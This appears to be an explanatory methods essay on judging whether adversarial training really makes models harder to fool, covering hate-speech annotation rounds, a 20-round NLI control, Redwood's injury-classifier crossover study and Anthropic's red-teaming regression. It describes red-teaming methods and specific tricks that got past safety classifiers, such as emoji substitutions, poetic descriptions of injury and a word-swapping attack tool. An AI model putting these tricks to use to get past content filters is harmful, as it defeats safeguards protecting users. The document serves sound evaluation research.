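The earlier retraining did help. On the round-4 entries, the third model scored 74.83 and the first scored 60.91. Neither had trained on those entries, which the annotators had aimed at the fourth model. The comparison probably understates the gain, because the fourth model is closely related to the third and is likely to share its weaknesses.

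### Checks from outside the annotator pool

A fixed test written by someone else avoids both problems, because its author does not practise against the models or target a particular one. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is such a test. Its 3,728 short texts cover 29 abilities, such as telling a slur from a harmless word with the same spelling. The lead author wrote most of the texts, and ten annotators checked the labels. Vidgen and colleagues report that accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% for their first model to 95% for their fourth.

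The first model scored lower than a program that called every text hateful would have, since 69% of the texts are hateful. But the rise to 95% is far too large to be due to chance, and the annotators' growing skill cannot have distorted it, because they did not write the test.

The annotators did, however, write the training data, and Vidgen and colleagues warn that the advice they gave annotators in round 2 overlaps with HateCheck. The overlap is extensive, since the advice listed tactics such as counter-speech, negation, harmless swearing, abuse of objects, swapped letters and extra spaces between letters, and HateCheck has a test for each of these. The two projects also shared two researchers and drew on much of the same literature about model weaknesses. From round 2 onwards, the models therefore trained on the kinds of text that HateCheck tests. They did learn to handle those texts,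 but HateCheck is weaker evidence of how they handle tactics that were not on the list. Röttger and colleagues similarly note that a good score on HateCheck, their test, rules out particular weaknesses but does not establish a general strength.

A follow-up project, *Hatemoji* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021), soon found a tactic that was not on the list. It began with a model that had been trained on all four rounds and scored 95.6% on HateCheck. Ten trained annotators then attacked the model with entries that each had to contain an emoji. The fooling rate rose by 35 percentage points to more than 60%, higher than in the first round. The rate rose because the model's training data had contained very few emoji, not because four rounds of retraining had made it worse. It still classified 83% of the stored text-only entries correctly.

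Retraining on one round of emoji data lowered the fooling rate by 24 points, and retraining on a second lowered it by only one more. The three models that the annotators attacked showed the same pattern on stored emoji entries, getting 58.5%, 75.7% and 75.9% right. The change in the fooling rate therefore matched the change in the model, and the second retraining, like the last step of the earlier project, brought almost no improvement.

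The annotators were changing too. At first they often replaced a slur or the name of a group with an emoji. By the final round the model had learned those substitutions, and the annotators had moved on to irony and mockery. Kirk and colleagues also warn that annotators can run out of ideas and begin to write simplistic entries, which would lower the fooling rate even if the model had not improved. Vidgen and colleagues describe the opposite, with annotators growing more skilled, and both could easily happen in a long project.

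### What the annotator identifiers could show

Like Nie and colleagues, Vidgen and colleagues kept some annotators' work out of the training data. The gap between development and test scores roughly shows how much unfamiliar writers lower the models' scores. It was about 8 points on round 2 and close to zero on rounds 3 and 4. The small gaps are hard to interpret. In the third round of the paper's first version, the test set consisted entirely of rewritten entries by the ten newcomers, while the development set also contained live entries by the original team. The test entries were therefore less familiar in style but of an easier kind, and these two differences could cancel out.

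The published data would allow a more direct study of the annotators' skill. *Dynamically Generated Hate Speech Dataset* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) labels every entry with an anonymous code for its author, the round, and whether the text is original or rewritten. Researchers can use these labels to work out who left, who joined and how much each person wrote.

In *AnnoBERT*, Yin, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) used the codes to help a classifier detect hate speech. They summarised each annotator's labelling habits as a short list of numbers and fed it to the classifier. They did not compare any annotator's success in early and late rounds.

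Such a comparison would take some work, because the dataset's documentation lists no column for whether an entry fooled the model. An analyst would have to rerun the entries through the original models or copies of them. The analyst could instead run each person's live entries from every round through one fixed model, but the later entries were aimed at other models, so a person who had become more skilled could still appear to have got worse.

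## Twenty rounds with an unchanged model as a control

The hate-speech project had no group of annotators who kept attacking the same model, so we cannot tell from its results how the fooling rate would have changed without retraining. Wallace and colleagues included such a group when they collected 20 rounds of sentences for natural language inference, the task used in Adversarial NLI. Until then, similar projects had stopped after one to three rounds.

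Three separate crowds worked in parallel, at the same time of day. In every round, each crowd wrote 550 sentences about the same ten passages. The first crowd had no model to fool. The second, the fixed-model arm, had 104 workers and faced a model that never changed. The third had 121 workers and faced a model that the researchers retrained after every round.

The fooling rate stayed roughly constant against the unchanged model and fell against the retrained one. If the workers had been getting worse at the task or running out of ideas, the rate should have fallen for both groups of workers. Most of the fall therefore probably came from changes in the model.

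### Subtracting one trend from the other

Wallace and colleagues wanted to know which way of collecting sentences gives the best training data, and they did not use the unchanged model to correct the fooling rate. Their design allows it, though. By the formula from the first section, the log-odds of a break change by the attackers' gain in ability minus the model's gain in resistance. The resistance of the unchanged model cannot grow, so any change in that arm comes from the attackers. Subtracting gives

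estimated gain in resistance = change in log-odds in the fixed-model arm − change in log-odds in the retrained arm

Economists call this a difference of differences. Suppose the rate in the retrained arm falls from 30% to 18%, a drop of 0.67 in log-odds. The estimate then depends on what happened in the other arm (these numbers are invented):

| Fixed-model arm, first round to last | Change in log-odds | Estimated gain in resistance |
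|---|---|---|
| 30% to 40% | +0.44 | 1.11 |
| 30% to 30% | 0 | 0.67 |
| 30% to 24% | −0.31 | 0.36 |
| 30% to 18% | −0.67 | 0 |

The real experiment resembles the row where the fixed-model arm stays at 30%, so the correction is close to zero. A developer who looked only at the retrained arm would have reached about the right answer, but could not have known that without the fixed-model arm.

The subtraction removes anything that affects both crowds equally. In both arms, workers learn how the task works and what the checkers accept, and some leave while others join. Both crowds also write about the same ten passages for 20 rounds, producing about 1,100 sentences per passage in each arm, so the obvious ideas must eventually run out. Running the crowds at the same time of day helps too, because people who look for crowdsourcing work in the morning may differ from those who look at night.

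Attackers may have changed even if their success rate against the fixed model stays flat. Practice may have raised the rate while a shortage of ideas lowered it by the same amount. This doesn't affect the subtraction, which uses only the net change.

The estimate is also noisier than either trend. With 550 sentences and a fooling rate near 30%, one round's rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points from chance alone. Comparing the first and last rounds in two arms uses four such rates, so the standard error of the comparison is about 4 points, and a real difference of 5 points could easily go unnoticed. Averaging the first five and the last five rounds reduces the standard error to less than 2 points.

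Even the 2-point error is optimistic, because it treats every sentence as independent. If 20 people share a round and their personal fooling rates typically differ from the average by 15 points, chance variation in who takes part adds more than 3 points of error. That brings the total for one round to about 4 points. Wallace and colleagues saw this kind of variation against their unchanged model.

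### What the subtraction leaves in

The calculation assumes that the attackers' ability changes by the same amount in both arms. If it does not, the estimate equals the true gain in resistance minus any extra ability that attackers in the retrained arm gained compared with those in the fixed-model arm.

The two arms contained different people, and Wallace and colleagues do not report assigning them at random. A constant difference in skill cancels in log-odds when each arm is compared with its own first round, but a difference in who leaves does not. As the retrained model gets harder to fool, its attackers succeed less often, and the less successful may give up. The remaining attackers would then be stronger than those in the other arm, and subtracting the other arm's change would understate the model's improvement. If the best attackers leave out of boredom or frustration, the subtraction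 would overstate it.

Random assignment would address differences between the groups at the start, but not those that arise when workers leave one group at a higher rate than another. It is feasible with crowdworkers. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned workers to write questions that would fool a BERT model, questions that would fool a slightly stronger ELECTRA model, or ordinary questions with no model present. All three groups saw the same passages and received the same base pay. The study collected over 150,000 questions and cost about $50,000, including pilots, or roughly 33 cents a question. At that price, a fixed-model arm of 11,000 sentences would cost less than $4,000, though this is a rough estimate because the tasks differ.

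Attackers in the two arms also have different opportunities to learn. Someone who attacks the same model for weeks can collect tricks that work on that model in particular. In the retrained arm, some of those tricks stop working after every round. This is a real gain in resistance if retraining repaired a general weakness. But a trick can also stop working because the new model has different quirks, in which case a fresh attacker would find it as easy to fool as the old one.

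In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) measured how many attacks fail for this second reason. They had people write reading-comprehension questions that a model answered wrongly. They then retrained the same type of model on the same data as before, without the new questions, changing only the random starting point and the order of the examples. The original models got none of the test questions exactly right, because only questions they had answered wrongly were included. The retrained models got 11.6% right for BiDAF, an older, weaker model, 18.9% for BERT and 16.1% for RoBERTa.

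When Bartolo and colleagues expanded RoBERTa's training data with 10,000 questions it had answered wrongly, its score on the test questions rose from zero to 34.7%. Nearly half of that gain came from training the model again rather than from the added questions, so comparing the two scores overstates the effect of the attacks.

The error is probably smaller for the difference of differences. Suppose workers fool a model on 30% of tries, always with tricks they found on its predecessor. If 16% of those tricks fail on a fresh copy and the workers find no new ones, the rate falls to about 25%, a drop of 0.24 in log-odds, even though resistance has not improved. Real workers do find new tricks, and a general idea such as "ask about two things at once" should survive retraining better than one exact question. Still, the error makes the retrained model look more resistant than it is.

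The opposite error arises if a better model leads its attackers to write stronger attacks, as in the dialogue-safety project. The subtraction then underestimates the model's improvement. Nobody has measured which error was larger in the 20-round experiment.

### A test written by experts

Wallace and colleagues also tested models on sentences written by experts, so changes in the two crowds could not affect the test sentences. Models trained on sentences from the retrained arm made 26% fewer errors on this test than models trained on sentences that workers wrote with no model present. This is a relative reduction, so an error rate of 20%, for example, would fall to 14.8%.

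This result supports the view that the model really improved as the fooling rate fell, since the crowd's habits and practice had no part in writing the test. However, it compares two sets of training data, whereas the fooling rates compare successive models in one arm. A model can also gain a lot from extra data of any kind, and the 26% leaves out any such gain that both sets provide.

The result is also less obvious than it sounds, because Kaushik and colleagues found that BERT models trained on ordinary questions did significantly better than those trained on adversarial questions on 9 of 12 outside datasets. Adversarial training usually helped on other adversarial test sets. Their study collected only one round of data, however, and Wallace and colleagues argue that a few rounds cover too few kinds of sentence, while many rounds together can cover most of what a task requires. If they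 are right, a fall in the fooling rate over two or three rounds is weaker evidence of general robustness than the same fall over twenty.

### How quickly attackers improve

The flat line against the unchanged model describes a crowd. Measurements of individual people point to more learning, though there are few of them.

The smallest is the self-study by Romero Diaz and colleagues, whose lone annotator did better in each of four sessions. They also worked in pairs, whose success ratios were 0.57, 0.60, 0.58 and 0.62. They attribute the lack of a clear trend to changes in the pairs' members between sessions. The samples are too small to support much of a contrast between the two series. The pairs wrote 32 scored questions, about eight per session, so each ratio has a standard error of around 0.17. Apart from the lone annotator's first session, every difference in either series could be due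 to chance.

A much better measurement comes from *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), a study of ways to stop chatbots from giving offensive replies. Crowdworkers talked to various chatbots and tried to provoke unsafe replies, which other people then rated. The researchers fitted the log-odds of an unsafe reply with a separate term for each chatbot, so their estimates of learning are in the same unit as the formula used here:

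| Difference between two replies | Difference in log-odds of an unsafe reply |
|---|---|
| The worker has done one more task | +0.04 |
| The reply comes one utterance later in the conversation | +0.14 |
| The worker received improved instructions | +0.19 |
| The worker will eventually do one more task in total | +0.06 |

At 0.04 per task, a worker would need about 17 tasks to gain the 0.7 that the lone annotator gained between the second and fourth sessions. A worker who provoked unsafe replies 5% of the time at first would do so about 10% of the time after 20 more tasks. The fit assumes that every task adds the same amount, which cannot continue indefinitely, but success clearly rises with practice. The improved instructions, which suggested open questions about sensitive topics instead of swearing, had about the same effect as five tasks of practice.

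The rise within a conversation is much steeper. It totals 1.7 in log-odds between the second and fourteenth utterances, enough to raise a rate of 5% to 22%. The researchers believe that workers were discovering the weak points of the particular chatbot they were talking to. A chatbot may also reply worse once a conversation has turned nasty, even if the worker has learned nothing, and this could explain some of the rise. If most of the rise is due to learning, attackers learn about one model much faster than they gain general skill, and people in the fixed-model arm can keep what they learn about their model.

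The +0.06 in the table reflects which workers stay. Workers who went on to do many tasks were better from the start, and a separate fit using only each person's first task confirms this. Anyone who compared experienced workers with beginners would mistake part of this difference for learning. The main fit puts a worker on the last of ten tasks and a worker who left after one task 0.90 apart. Practice accounts for 0.36 of that gap, or two fifths, and the other 0.54 comes from the difference between people who stay and people who leave.

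Two larger studies provide less evidence about learning than their size suggests. Bartolo and colleagues report that workers beat BiDAF 59.4% of the time, BERT 47.1% and RoBERTa 44.0%, but not how any worker's success changed with practice. All of their workers had first completed a screening task against BiDAF, the weakest of the three models, and that practice may have slightly widened the gap between it and the others.

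Kaushik and colleagues give no learning curve either, but they do show people adapting to a model. In samples of 1,130 questions each, workers with no model wrote 148 questions beginning with "when", while those facing BERT wrote 103. Because workers were assigned at random, the difference must come from the model's presence or from chance. Among the questions that fooled BERT, only 50 began with "when". The ELECTRA group shows the same pattern for questions about dates. In samples of 1,456, there were 223 from workers with no model, 157 from those facing ELECTRA, and 86 among the questions that fooled it.

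These counts separate how often people try a kind of attack from how often it works, which the analysis of Adversarial NLI could not do. Questions about dates fooled the models only about half as often as the average question, and workers wrote about 30% fewer of them. But this had a tiny effect on the fooling rate. If the BERT group had written as many "when" questions as the group with no model, its fooling rate would have been only about 2% lower in relative terms, for example 29.3% instead of 30%. The larger gains in the chatbot study must come from something other than dropping one unpromising kind of question.

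Better tools can also strengthen attackers without any practice. In *Models in the Loop*, every group faced the same model, but some had software that suggested questions. The suggestions raised the verified fooling rate and shortened the time per verified failure, even where each question took longer to write. A fixed-model arm corrects for such a change only if attackers in both arms get the new tool at the same time.

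### Why a crowd can stand still while its members learn

Even if individuals improve, turnover keeps replacing practised people with beginners, which may be one reason the rate against the unchanged model stayed flat.

Suppose everyone gains 0.1 in log-odds for each round they take part in, and that an average beginner fools an unchanged model 30% of the time. After every round, some share of the pool leaves at random and beginners take their places. Treating each pool as if all its members had the average amount of practice gives these results for round 20:

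| Share of the pool replaced after each round | Average earlier rounds of practice | Fooling rate in round 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 74% |
| 10% | 7.8 | 48% |
| 50% | 1.0 | 32% |

People learn equally fast in all three pools. When half of them leave each round, average practice levels off within the first five rounds, at about one round per person. The fooling rate then stays at 32%, which is too close to 30% to tell apart with 550 sentences a round. A team that never changes keeps accumulating practice, and its fooling rate more than doubles.

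In practice, attackers don't leave at random. In the chatbot study, better attackers tended to stay, which would push a crowd's rate up over time even without learning. A crowd can also lose its best people to a better-paid task.

The published totals do not show how much worker turnover there was in the 20-round experiment. The 104 workers in the fixed-model arm wrote an average of about 106 sentences each. The same workers could have returned every round and written about five sentences each time, or about five new workers could have joined each round, written about a hundred sentences each, and left. The variation between rounds suggests that the mix of workers did change somewhat. Besides turnover, the other possible explanations are a shortage of new ideas about the ten passages and learning that was mostly complete by the end of the first round.

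These explanations imply different things for other projects. If turnover kept the crowd's rate flat, a small team like Vidgen and colleagues' hate-speech annotators could have improved a great deal over the same number of rounds. In that case, a developer could not use the crowd's flat rate in place of the control the team lacked.

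## The same contractors against four classifiers

In the 20-round experiment, one crowd attacked the unchanged model and a different crowd attacked the retrained one, so a difference between the crowds could look like a difference between the models. Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI alignment lab, avoided this problem in 2022 by having the same people attack old and new models in rotation. The attackers needed about twice as long to break the last model as the first.

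### A filter for injuries

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which a language model trained on fan fiction reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth. A classifier then scores the new sentence for the risk that it introduces an injury, which means anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, including illness and death. If the score is above a threshold, the system discards the sentence and generates another. An attacker breaks the classifier by writing a sentence that introduces an injury but scores below the threshold.

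The injury can be implied. In one successful attack, a character says he will text something about the weather if he wounds another man. In the fourth sentence, he has sent a text forecasting snow.

Redwood trained four classifiers, each time adding the results of one more kind of attack to the training data:

| Classifier | Snippets added from attacks | Injuries missed in ordinary stories (of 2,447) | Harmless snippets rejected |
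|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 2 | 25.5% |
| + manual | 1,492 that contractors wrote by hand | 3 | 27.0% |
| + paraphrases | 12,514 machine rewordings of such attacks | 2 | 27.8% |
| + tool-assisted | 4,904 that contractors wrote with an attack tool | 2 | 24.5% |

All four classifiers used the same type of model. They also had the same number of training snippets (166,210), because the researchers removed one ordinary snippet for every one they added. Adversarial NLI, by contrast, switched to a stronger type of model in its second round and added more data along with the attacks.

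A classifier can also become hard to break by rejecting nearly everything. To prevent this, Ziegler and colleagues made each threshold as strict as they could without noticeably lowering the quality of the stories. Readers who compared filtered with unfiltered sentences preferred the filtered ones between 49.2% and 49.6% of the time for all four classifiers, where 50% means no loss of quality. The final classifier rejected no more harmless snippets than the baseline did, so it did not gain resistance by becoming stricter about ordinary text.

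### Contractors who were improving

Redwood already had the usual before-and-after comparison. It retrained the classifier partway through collecting the tool-assisted attacks, and the contractors' time per successful attack then rose from 13 minutes to 22, according to an earlier version of the paper.

The contractors also improved. They tended to submit ambiguous sentences, so the researchers showed them how other people had labelled some of their work. Checkers judged 40% of the submissions injurious at the start and 70% by the end. If the contractors had kept submitting at the same pace, this improvement alone would have produced three quarters more confirmed failures per hour against an unchanged classifier. The increase from 13 to 22 minutes may therefore understate how much harder the classifier had become to fool. But the contractors may also have slowed down to take more care, which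 would make the increase overstate the change, and we can't tell from the two times alone which effect was larger.

### One classifier a day

For the final evaluation, Ziegler and colleagues used a crossover design, in which every attacker attacks every model. They put the four classifiers in a random order for each contractor and assigned the next one each day. Over 14 days, every contractor spent at least three days on each classifier. Contractors clocked in before starting, and the software clocked them out after five minutes of inactivity.

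The contractors did not know which classifier they were facing. The real thresholds ranged from 0.17% to 0.21%, which could have identified the classifiers, so the researchers rescaled the displayed scores to make every threshold appear as 5%. Hiding the classifier's identity helps keep effort equal, since people might give up sooner on a model they expect to be tough. The blinding can't be perfect, because a contractor who struggles all day can guess that the classifier is one of the harder ones.

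Each attack began with a violent sentence that the story generator had written. The contractor edited the sentence, watching the score change, until the score fell below the threshold. Two other contractors then judged whether the sentence still introduced an injury, and a third settled any disagreement. The time to break was the total working time spent on a classifier divided by the number of confirmed failures.

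The time contractors needed to find a break rose with each successive classifier, from 13 minutes for the baseline to 26 for the final one. Doubling the time roughly halves the chance of a break in any one minute, which lowers the log-odds by about 0.7 when breaks are rare. In an ordinary before-and-after test, attackers who improved with practice as much as the lone annotator did could have hidden the whole gain.

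The doubling was not an effect of changing attackers, because the same contractors supplied the hours for both the baseline and the final classifier. Nobody could join or leave between the two, and differences in individual skill cancel without any statistical adjustment. Contractors may well have improved during the 14 days, but the random order spread their early and late days across all four classifiers.

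The rotation still leaves a smaller problem because contractors carry ideas from one classifier to the next. Someone who has learned to fool the final classifier may break the baseline quickly the next day, while a trick that works on the baseline may be useless against the final classifier. This would make the gap between the two look wider than if separate groups of beginners had attacked them. Changing classifiers daily also limits how well contractors get to know each one. A full day gave them a chance to learn tricks specific to one classifier, as Ziegler and colleagues note, but a determined attacker might spend weeks on it.

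Scoring probably had the opposite effect, making the robustness gain look smaller. Checkers could answer "Unsure" when labelling the training data, but after a miscommunication with a supplier they had to choose between "Yes" and "No" in the evaluation. Many borderline sentences therefore counted as classifier failures. Contractors had produced more of these when attacking tougher classifiers, so the lenient scoring probably helped them most against the final one. One researcher also rated the severity of ten attacks on each classifier, without knowing which classifier they targeted, and rated those on the later classifiers somewhat milder. Finding an equally clear injury might have taken more than twice as long against the final classifier.

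### Why the contractors spent equal time

Ziegler and colleagues had the contractors spend about the same amount of time attacking each classifier, rather than make the same number of attacks on each. They explain that some people may be relatively better against one classifier than another, so an equal number of attacks could bias the comparison.

Suppose Ana takes 10 minutes to break the baseline and 20 to break the final classifier, while Ben takes 20 and 80. The final classifier is twice as hard for Ana and four times as hard for Ben.

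| | Baseline | Final classifier | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per break, equal number of breaks each | 15 | 50 | 3.3 |
| Ben's share of the working time | 67% | 80% | |
| Minutes per break, equal time each | 13.3 | 32 | 2.4 |
| Ben's share of the working time | 50% | 50% | |

If both contractors must produce the same number of breaks, Ben spends far longer on the final classifier, and his hours make up a larger share of the total there than on the baseline. The mix of attackers then changes between the two measurements, much as it does with turnover, even though the same two people did both. If they work for equal time instead, each supplies half of the hours on both classifiers.

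The ratio is still an average over people. Equal time gives more weight to fast attackers because they contribute more of the breaks, so 2.4 is closer to Ana's ratio than to Ben's. A developer who worries mainly about the most skilled attackers may prefer this weighting.

### How much a better tool helps

Contractors in the main evaluation used an attack tool. It highlighted the words with the most influence on the score, and clicking on a word brought up plausible replacements, sorted by how far each would lower the score. In a smaller experiment, contractors attacked the baseline and the final classifier both with this tool and without it. Ziegler and colleagues report these times, with 95% intervals in brackets:

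| Minutes per confirmed failure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 (16–24) | 13 (12–14) |
| Final classifier | 44 (31–67) | 26 (24–29) |

This is the four-cell table from the start, with all four cells filled. The model changes down each column, and the attackers' equipment changes across each row.

On the baseline, the tool cut the time contractors took to break the classifier from 20 minutes to 13, so they broke the same classifier about 1.5 times as often per hour. On a log scale, where effects that multiply can be added, the tool's effect was about three fifths as large as that of all the adversarial training.

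A developer who introduced such a tool between rounds would get a badly distorted result. Testing the baseline by hand and the final classifier with the tool would give times of 20 and 26 minutes, a rise of only 30%. If the tool had been available only in the first round, the times would be 13 and 44 minutes, and the model would seem more than three times as hard to break. The true ratio is about 2, whether both classifiers are tested by hand or both with the tool.

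Without the tool, the exact ratio is 2.2, and the published intervals imply a range of about 1.5 to 3.5, compared with 1.8 to 2.3 with the tool. Contractors working by hand found fewer failures per hour, so their times are less certain. These ranges are probably too narrow, because Ziegler and colleagues calculated the uncertainty in the tool-assisted times by resampling individual attacks, as if ten attacks by one contractor came from ten people. Adding contractors would help with this, but more hours from the same contractors would not.

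Contractors also attacked only one trained copy of each classifier. The researchers had trained 25 versions of each, with different settings and random starting points, and kept the one that did best in their tests. The experiment shows that this copy of the final classifier was harder to break than this copy of the baseline, but repeating the training and selection might produce a somewhat larger or smaller gap.

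A casual test of the tool gave a misleading estimate of its effect. The earlier version of the paper reports that one contractor tried an intermediate classifier with and without the tool before the smaller experiment. The contractor succeeded every 20 minutes with the tool but only once in three and a half hours without it, a tenfold difference, whereas the larger comparison found a factor of 1.5 to 1.7. A single success is weak evidence of a rate, and one in three and a half hours is statistically compatible with a true average of one every 38 minutes, less than twice the time with the tool. The contractor also found the work much more frustrating without the tool, which may have affected the result.

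### Attacks on one classifier tried on the others

Ziegler and colleagues took the attacks that had succeeded against each classifier and ran them on the other three, which required only computer time. Later classifiers consistently missed fewer of these attacks. The final classifier caught most of the attacks that had fooled earlier ones, but those that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on its predecessors.

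In the hate-speech project, even a model that was no better than another could catch some of the attacks aimed at it. Testing in both directions addresses this problem. If the baseline and the final classifier had been equally resistant but had different weaknesses, each would have caught a similar share of the attacks aimed at the other. The shares were lopsided, which suggests that the final classifier was more resistant. Most attacks that fooled it would also have fooled the baseline, which suggests that adversarial training fixed some of the baseline's weaknesses without adding many new ones.

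The dialogue-safety project found a similar pattern, but its later workers may have been more skilled. Redwood's contractors attacked all four classifiers during the same two weeks, so a difference in their general skill cannot explain the pattern in Redwood's results. The tougher classifiers may still have led them to write subtler sentences.

### Would other attackers find it harder too?

The rotation held the attackers constant, but they were one group with its own habits. Redwood used its contractors both to write training attacks and to evaluate the classifiers, so the evaluators were neither new to the task nor held out from training.

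Surge AI, a data-labelling company that supplied some of the contractors, says it chose people with a background in creative writing, some understanding of machine learning, and patience. Basic tricks such as euphemisms and double negatives failed, but the team found several that worked. One was to state that something must happen to prevent an injury and then that it did not happen. Another was to describe the injury poetically, with blood as a "wine-colored wetness". Once a trick worked, the team tried variations on it. Surge AI expected the old tricks to fail once Redwood had updated the classifier.

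If the contractors' favourite tricks did fail against the final classifier, that could explain part of the doubling. An experienced contractor could still use those tricks on the baseline but would have to invent new ones for the final classifier. A newcomer would have to invent tricks for both, and might find the two classifiers closer in difficulty. Daniel Ziegler, the paper's lead author, told Filan in the podcast episode *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* that the contractors had used a handful of similar strategies and that others almost certainly existed. He called the results "a little bit disappointing", with gains against the kinds of attack used in training but probably little progress against some others.

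In a follow-up post, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Ziegler (writing as dmz, 2022) said the Redwood team had come to suspect that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to detect the style of these attacks and being stricter with text in that style, without necessarily becoming more robust elsewhere.

The training data makes this plausible. About 10% of the ordinary story snippets were injurious, compared with 62% of the tool-assisted ones. A sentence that seems to have had its words swapped one at a time is therefore much more likely to be injurious, whatever it describes, and a classifier can improve its predictions by learning to spot such sentences. The final classifier's threshold was 0.18%, so raising a sentence's score from 0.1% to 0.2% is enough to block it. The same post reports that the classifier scored more than 99% of one set of tool-assisted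 attacks below 50%, so it had not learned to identify them with any confidence, but small increases in score could still have produced much of the gain.

The two-way replay can't rule this out. A classifier that had merely learned the style would also catch most attacks aimed at its predecessors, and any attack that got past it would probably get past them too.

When contractors worked without the tool, their time rose from 20 minutes against the baseline to 44 against the final classifier, at least as large an increase as with the tool. This is some evidence against the narrowest version of the suspicion, that the classifier had learned only to spot the tool's word swaps. If it had, contractors working by hand should have found the two classifiers about equally easy to fool. But the final classifier had also trained on handwritten attacks and paraphrases of them, so it could also have learned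 the contractors' writing habits.

After the paper came out, a member of Redwood's staff attacked the final classifier with the tool and found a much cruder failure than the contractors usually found with hints and metaphors. In the story, a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, but first he shouts a string of unrelated phrases about patrol vehicles and watercraft. The classifier gave this a 0.10% chance of being injurious. According to dmz, finding it took around 40 minutes.

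That is longer than the contractors' average of 26 minutes, but the two figures are hard to compare because the staff member was looking for a far more blatant failure, could write the opening of the story as well as its last sentence, and had inside knowledge of the system. The example shows that one person could still find a blatant failure in less than an hour. Nobody timed the same search against the baseline, so we can't tell from it whether adversarial training had made such failures harder to find.

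The contractors had little reason to look for such failures. They were told to push the score as low as possible while keeping the sentence injurious, which favours sentences at the edge of the definition. Redwood also updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks, so contractors could keep using a successful tactic for a long time. The follow-up post suggests retraining after many small batches instead, so that contractors have to keep finding new tactics.

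The classifiers can also be compared without attackers, by counting their failures on ordinary stories. Redwood's contractors labelled 100,033 random snippets, of which 2,447 were injurious, and each classifier missed two or three of those. These counts are far too small to reveal a doubling of reliability, which would only reduce two misses to one. Ziegler and colleagues therefore compared the classifiers at looser thresholds, where all of them miss more injuries and a difference would be easier to see, but found no meaningful difference there either.

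## Adjusting for who attacked: Anthropic's 324 crowdworkers

Redwood was able to have a small team spend equal time on every classifier. That is rarely possible with a large crowd, where people come and go and some do far more work than others. The alternative is to estimate afterwards how effective each attacker was and adjust for it when comparing the models. Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, tried this early on. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports 38,961 attacks by 324 crowdworkers on twelve language models.

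### Twelve models and an uneven crowd

The models came in three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters) and four types. The plain model had one sample conversation in its prompt, and the prompted model had fourteen showing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The rejection-sampling model generated sixteen replies and kept the two that a separate scoring model rated least harmful. Anthropic trained the fourth type with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to minimise harm as rated by the same scoring model.

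Workers tried to make the assistant say harmful things in conversations of about four turns, then rated their own success from 0 to 4. The researchers assigned models at random and did not tell workers which one they faced. They estimated that the crowdworkers cost at least $60,000, or about $1.50 per attack.

Random assignment should spread strong attackers evenly over the models, but works less well when a few people make most of the attacks. Here about 50 people made about 80% of the attacks, averaging roughly 620 each, while the others averaged 28. Even if those 50 had each made the same number of attacks, differences in skill would average out only as well as among 77 equally active people. Skill also varied widely, with some workers clearly better than average at drawing out harmful replies and others clearly worse.

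### How the adjustment works

Ganguli and colleagues used a linear mixed model, a type of regression. In its simplest form it is

rating of an attack = model effect + personal effect + noise

The model effect is the average rating that an average attacker would give their attacks on a given model. The personal effect is how far one attacker's ratings tend to lie above or below that average, whichever model they attack. Noise is everything else that makes ratings differ between conversations.

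Raw averages can rank two models wrongly when a stronger attacker happens to draw one of them more often. In this invented example, each cell gives an average rating and the number of attacks:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Ines | 3.0 (20 attacks) | 2.5 (80 attacks) |
| Tom | 1.5 (80 attacks) | 1.0 (20 attacks) |
| Raw average | 1.8 | 2.2 |

Both people find the new model half a point harder to attack, but its raw average is higher because Ines made most of the attacks on it. Comparing each person's results on the two models recovers the true difference of −0.5.

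With hundreds of attackers, many of whom made only a few attempts, individual averages are unreliable. The regression therefore treats personal effects as draws from a bell curve centred on zero, estimates how wide the curve is, and pulls each person's estimate towards the centre:

estimated personal effect = n / (n + k) × the person's average deviation

Here n is the person's number of attacks, and k is the variance of the noise divided by the variance between people. Suppose the standard deviation is 1.5 rating points for the noise and 0.5 between people. Then k is 2.25 / 0.25 = 9. A worker who makes five attacks and averages one point above expectation gets an estimate of 5/14, or 0.36, because a few lucky conversations could easily explain the result. A worker with the same average over 620 attacks gets 0.99.

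This pull towards the average also affects the comparison between models. With k = 9, the regression puts the new model in the example 0.39 points below the old one instead of 0.5, because it attributes a little of Ines's skill to the model she mostly attacked. If each attacker makes 600 attacks in the same proportions, the estimate is 0.48. Under random assignment, such errors cancel on average because strong attackers are equally likely to be assigned to any model. When attackers choose their own targets, it is safer to estimate each person's effect freely, without the pull, so that models are compared only within each person's attacks.

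Either version needs enough people who attacked more than one model. If Ines had attacked only the new model and Tom only the old one, two cells of the table would be empty, as they are with successive rounds. Not everyone has to attack every model. If one group attacked models A and B and another attacked B and C, their results are enough to compare A with C. But the mixed model gives an answer even when no attackers link two models, because it then assumes the two sets of attackers are equally good on average. This is the assumption of constant annotator quality in Adversarial NLI, and it is easy to miss here because users don't have to state it when they run the software. Anthropic's released data lists an attacker number and a model for every attack, so anyone can count the links.

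### What the re-analysis covers

In an appendix, Ganguli and colleagues fit the regression to two outcomes: the workers' own ratings and the lowest score the scoring model gave the assistant during the conversation. Besides the personal effect, they include the size and type of the model under attack, the crowdwork platform, and the harmfulness of the attack plan. Workers wrote the plan before the conversation began, so the model could not have influenced it.

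The main results held after the adjustment. Rejection sampling was the hardest type to attack, the plain and prompted models were about equally easy, and RLHF models became harder to attack as their size increased. The appendix gives no coefficients, so readers cannot see how much the adjustment changed the estimates.

Ganguli and colleagues present this as a control for both unusually effective and unusually prolific workers. It adjusts well for the effective workers but only partly for the prolific ones, because the 50 busiest people still largely determine the estimated differences between models. If RLHF had blocked only those people's favourite tactics, a single effect per worker would not show it. Refitting without the busiest workers would be a simple check.

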